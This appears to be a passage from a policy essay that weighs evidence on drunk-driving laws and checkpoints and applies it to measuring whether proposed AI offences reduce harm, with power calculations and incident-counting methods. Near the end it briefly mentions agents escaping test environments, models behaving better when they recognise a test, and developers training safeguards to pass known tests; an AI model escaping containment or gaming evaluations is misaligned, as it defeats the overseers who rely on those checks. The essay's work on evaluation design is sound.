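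AAA says impaired driving is "nearly 18%" lower in states that actively enforce their laws. The figure comes from Lenk, Nelson and colleagues (2016). *Sobriety checkpoint and open container laws in the United States* combined a national survey of self-reported driving after drinking with a survey of state police. Having an open-container law made no significant difference. Drink-driving was 17.6% lower in states where police carried out open-container enforcement, "regardless of having a law". States with more active police probably differ in many other ways, and people may be less willing to admit to drink-driving where police pursue it.

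AAA also cites a 7% reduction in the alcohol-impaired death rate between 1986 and 2005. The dates match Wright and Lee's data, so the figure probably comes from the 2021 published version of their study. Their working paper has the strongest evidence for the rule, but in the same county comparison, bicycle-helmet laws also appear to reduce drunk-driving deaths, by more than half as much as open-container laws do. The helmet result is only borderline significant, but it suggests that the method is measuring something other than the effects of the laws. The open-container effect also disappears on holidays and late on weekend nights, when drunk driving is at its worst.

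Wright and Lee calculate that open-container laws in every state could have saved 2,700 lives a year, a fifth of all drunk-driving deaths at the time. This is hard to believe, and the arithmetic seems to be wrong. The average county in their sample had about 11 fatal drunk-driving crashes a year per 100,000 people, roughly twice the national death rate, probably because small rural counties count as much as cities. A fall of 1.02 crashes per 100,000 people is about 9% in such a county, but it becomes 20% when applied to the whole population.

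AAA's own estimate is lower. In December 2025, AAA estimated that universal adoption would save 143 lives a year, and by June 2026 it had raised this to 161 while citing the same studies. Responsibility.org quotes a 5.1% reduction in fatal crashes from a study by Daniel Eisenberg, who compared states, which makes it hard to separate one law's effect from another's.

There is better evidence that open-container laws address a real problem than that they reduce it. NHTSA cites a San Diego study in which more than half of arrested drunk drivers had drunk in their vehicles soon after buying the alcohol. The laws may well reduce this drinking, but nobody has shown that they do. That lack of proof is tolerable for a rule that places almost no burden on drivers and carries only a fine.

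### Checkpoints and the chance of being caught

The evidence for enforcement is stronger. Gwendolyn Bergen and colleagues (2014) reviewed ten evaluations of publicised sobriety checkpoints and found a median fall of 8.9% in fatal crashes involving alcohol. The Community Guide's *Motor Vehicle Injury Alcohol-Impaired Driving* lists estimates that random breath testing at checkpoints returns between 2 and 57 times what it costs. Benefits exceed costs in every estimate, but the range is too wide to be much use for budgeting.

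Mexico introduced sobriety checkpoints in different places at different times, which lets researchers compare places with and without them. *Evaluation of the national sobriety checkpoints program in Mexico* covers 106 urban municipalities from 2005 to 2019. Road deaths per vehicle fell by 12.3% after the programme began, with an uncertainty range of 6.5% to 17.8%, and the decline was clearest after the second year. Nearly all of the municipalities eventually joined, so the comparison is mostly between early and late starters. If the early starters also fixed dangerous junctions sooner, some of the decline attributed to the programme is due to those repairs.

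Lenk and colleagues tried to separate the effect of allowing checkpoints from the effect of holding them. States that permitted checkpoints had 18.2% less self-reported drink-driving than states that did not. States that held them at least monthly had 40.6% less than states that held none. Once the researchers accounted for how often states held checkpoints, the difference between states with and without the law was no longer significant, presumably because the law works only if police set up checkpoints.

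Drivers also have to believe that police will catch them. Britain introduced a blood alcohol limit and roadside breath tests in 1967, with heavy publicity. Deaths and serious injuries on weekend nights fell sharply but soon began to return to their old level. According to Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation, the sociologist H. Laurence Ross's explanation was that the publicity made drivers overestimate their chance of being caught, and they gradually learned that it was lower. In 1970, police gave one breath test for every 2 million vehicle miles.

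An AI offence could easily follow the same course. Companies would hire compliance staff when the law took effect and lose interest if no inspector came. An evaluation in the first year would then overstate the law's lasting effect.

### How much credit belongs to layering

These findings concern individual laws, but the argument for a layered scheme is that the offences work well together. American history is little help in testing this, because states passed so many of the laws at about the same time. *Preventing Impaired Driving Opportunities and Problems* describes how the campaign led by Mothers Against Drunk Driving from 1980 brought much more press coverage and a fivefold rise in the number of drink-driving bills. In Wright and Lee's data, the number of states with a 0.08% limit rose by 48 between 1986 and 2005, the number with a stricter limit for young drivers by 45, and the number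 with an open-container law by 27. Public attitudes were also changing, and cars were becoming safer.

*The Effectiveness of Drinking and Driving Policies for Different Alcohol-Related Fatalities* estimates the effects of several laws side by side. A study described in SCRAM Systems' *Restricting Alcohol Access Can Save Lives* (2018) gives each state a single score for all of its alcohol policies, including taxes and Sunday sales bans. A score 10 percentage points higher was associated with 10% lower odds that a crash death involved alcohol. This is decent evidence that alcohol is involved in a smaller share of crash deaths in stricter states, but a single score cannot show whether the laws work better together.

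Suppose a blood alcohol limit prevents 7% of deaths and an open-container rule prevents 5%. If they work independently, the two together prevent 1 − 0.93 × 0.95, or about 11.7%. Only a larger reduction would suggest that combining them has an added benefit. *Association between alcohol-impaired driving enforcement-related strategies and alcohol-impaired driving* reports that combining checkpoints, patrols and open-container enforcement was associated with a larger fall in drink-driving than any one of them alone. But if each measure is useful, all three together should reduce drink-driving more than one, even if none of them makes the others more effective.

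To measure the extra effect of combining two laws, researchers would need states with neither law, states with each law alone and states with both. Even if these groups were the same size, the margin of error for the extra effect would be twice as large as for either law's average effect, so detecting it would take four times as much data as detecting an average effect of the same size. Nobody seems to have done this for the alcohol offences. Having separate offences also has advantages that death counts wouldn't measure, such as giving prosecutors a fallback charge.

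### Why AI law needs a different test

Suppose serious AI accidents happen twice a year, and a new offence reduces them by 20%, to 1.6 a year. If accidents happen independently and at a steady average rate, the number of years of records needed on each side of the change is:

*years = 7.84 × (a + b) ÷ (a − b)²*

Here *a* is the yearly rate before the law and *b* is the yearly rate after it. The 7.84 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of mistaking luck for a real effect, which gives the 1.96, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which gives the 0.84.

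For the AI law, this gives 7.84 × 3.6 ÷ 0.16, or about 176 years of records before the law and another 176 after it.

| Events a year | Time needed on each side to detect a 20% fall | To detect a 50% fall |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 176 years | 24 years |
| 20 | 18 years | 2 years and 4 months |
| 362 | 1 year | 7 weeks |
| 12,000 | 11 days | Less than 2 days |

With 12,000 drunk-driving deaths a year, comparing the year before a new law with the year after would be enough to detect a 20% fall if nothing else changed. That fall would be 2,400 deaths, while chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than 300. But deaths also change for other reasons. American drunk-driving deaths rose by about 14% between 2020 and 2021 without any change in the national limit, which is why researchers work hard to find comparison states where the law stayed the same.

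Politicians will judge an AI law long before 176 years have passed. If a law cut accidents from an average of 2 a year to 1.6, there would be about a 20% chance of no accidents in its first year and a 22% chance of three or more. Supporters would call the first result a triumph and opponents would call the second a failure, but one year's count is weak evidence of whether the law works. For a catastrophe expected once a century, detecting even a halving of the risk would take about 4,700 years of data from before the law and another 4,700 from after it.

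Comparison groups are also hard to find. A driver in Ohio is mostly subject to Ohio's laws, but a developer that changes its model to comply with a Californian law will probably release the same model in Texas. Hansen's method needs thousands of people just above and just below a threshold, and there are only a handful of frontier developers. AI also changes quickly. Two years after a law passed, more people would be using more capable models for riskier work, so accidents could double even if the law had prevented half of those that would otherwise have happened.

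### What regulators could count instead

Less serious events happen more often, so changes in their rate show up sooner. Incident reports are the obvious way to track them. Schwab and colleagues cite the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, which recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The increase is too large to be chance, but it could reflect more dangerous systems, more people using them, or more journalists writing about them. Schwab and colleagues also warn that such databases are incomplete.

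If a new law also requires companies to report incidents, the official count can rise even as harm falls. Suppose there are 100 incidents a year and companies report 20 of them. The law cuts incidents to 80, but companies now report half. The official count doubles from 20 to 40, although incidents have fallen by a fifth. A regulator should therefore start collecting reports a year or two before the new offences take effect, and check a sample of companies' logs to estimate how many incidents companies don't report.

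Near misses, such as an agent that escapes its test environment but is stopped before it does damage, are even more common, but companies have little obligation to disclose them. Schwab and colleagues cite research showing that neither California's frontier AI law nor the EU's AI Act requires developers to report near misses. The number recorded also depends on how much testing is done. If AISI doubled its number of test runs, it would probably record more unauthorised actions even if no model had become more dangerous. Regulators therefore need to measure the rate per run, using tests that stay the same from year to year.

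Penalties can discourage these reports, so US aviation authorities waive certain penalties for pilots who promptly report their own accidental violations to a scheme run by NASA. The scheme is good at finding hazards, but NASA warns against using the number of reports to estimate how common a problem is, because reporting is voluntary.

Near misses may also have different causes from disasters. Research on open-container laws gives a small example of how a substitute measure can mislead. Stuster and colleagues counted hit-and-run crashes at night, since drunk drivers often flee. In Maine, these crashes fell by 46% after the law changed, but the share of fatal crashes involving alcohol hardly changed. In South Dakota, hit-and-run crashes fell by only 8%, while the share of fatal crashes involving alcohol fell by a fifth. A regulator who had only the hit-and-run figures would have wrongly concluded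 that Maine was the success.

Failed safeguards are the easiest thing to count in large numbers, because an evaluator can run attacks automatically. Detecting a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1.6% takes about 17,000 attempts before and the same number after, which is manageable for a computer. Very low rates are harder to verify, because if safeguards stop all *n* attempts, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. Showing that a model meets the one-in-a-million limit suggested for the most dangerous capabilities would therefore take about 3 million attempts without a failure.

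Developers can train their safeguards to pass a known test, and models may behave better when they recognise one, so evaluators have to keep some of their attacks secret. Attackers also improve, so evaluators need to test last year's model against this year's attacks as well as comparing each year's results. Suppose last year's model failed 2% of the time against last year's attacks, and this year's model fails 3% of the time against this year's. If last year's model fails 5% of the time against this year's attacks, the safeguards have improved, but the attackers have improved faster. The public is in more danger than last year, but less than it would have been with the old safeguards. Evaluators can only run this test if developers keep old versions of their models.

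The open-container offence may be the easiest to evaluate, because inspectors can count breaches directly. A regulator could choose half of the registered sites at random for yearly inspections, then inspect every site at the end of the second year. If 10% of the sites without yearly inspections were keeping an unsealed model with an outside connection, compared with 5% of the sites with them, about 430 sites in each group would be enough to detect the difference. This would measure compliance rather than harm, but it would be a randomised experiment, and no one seems to have run one on open-container laws for alcohol.
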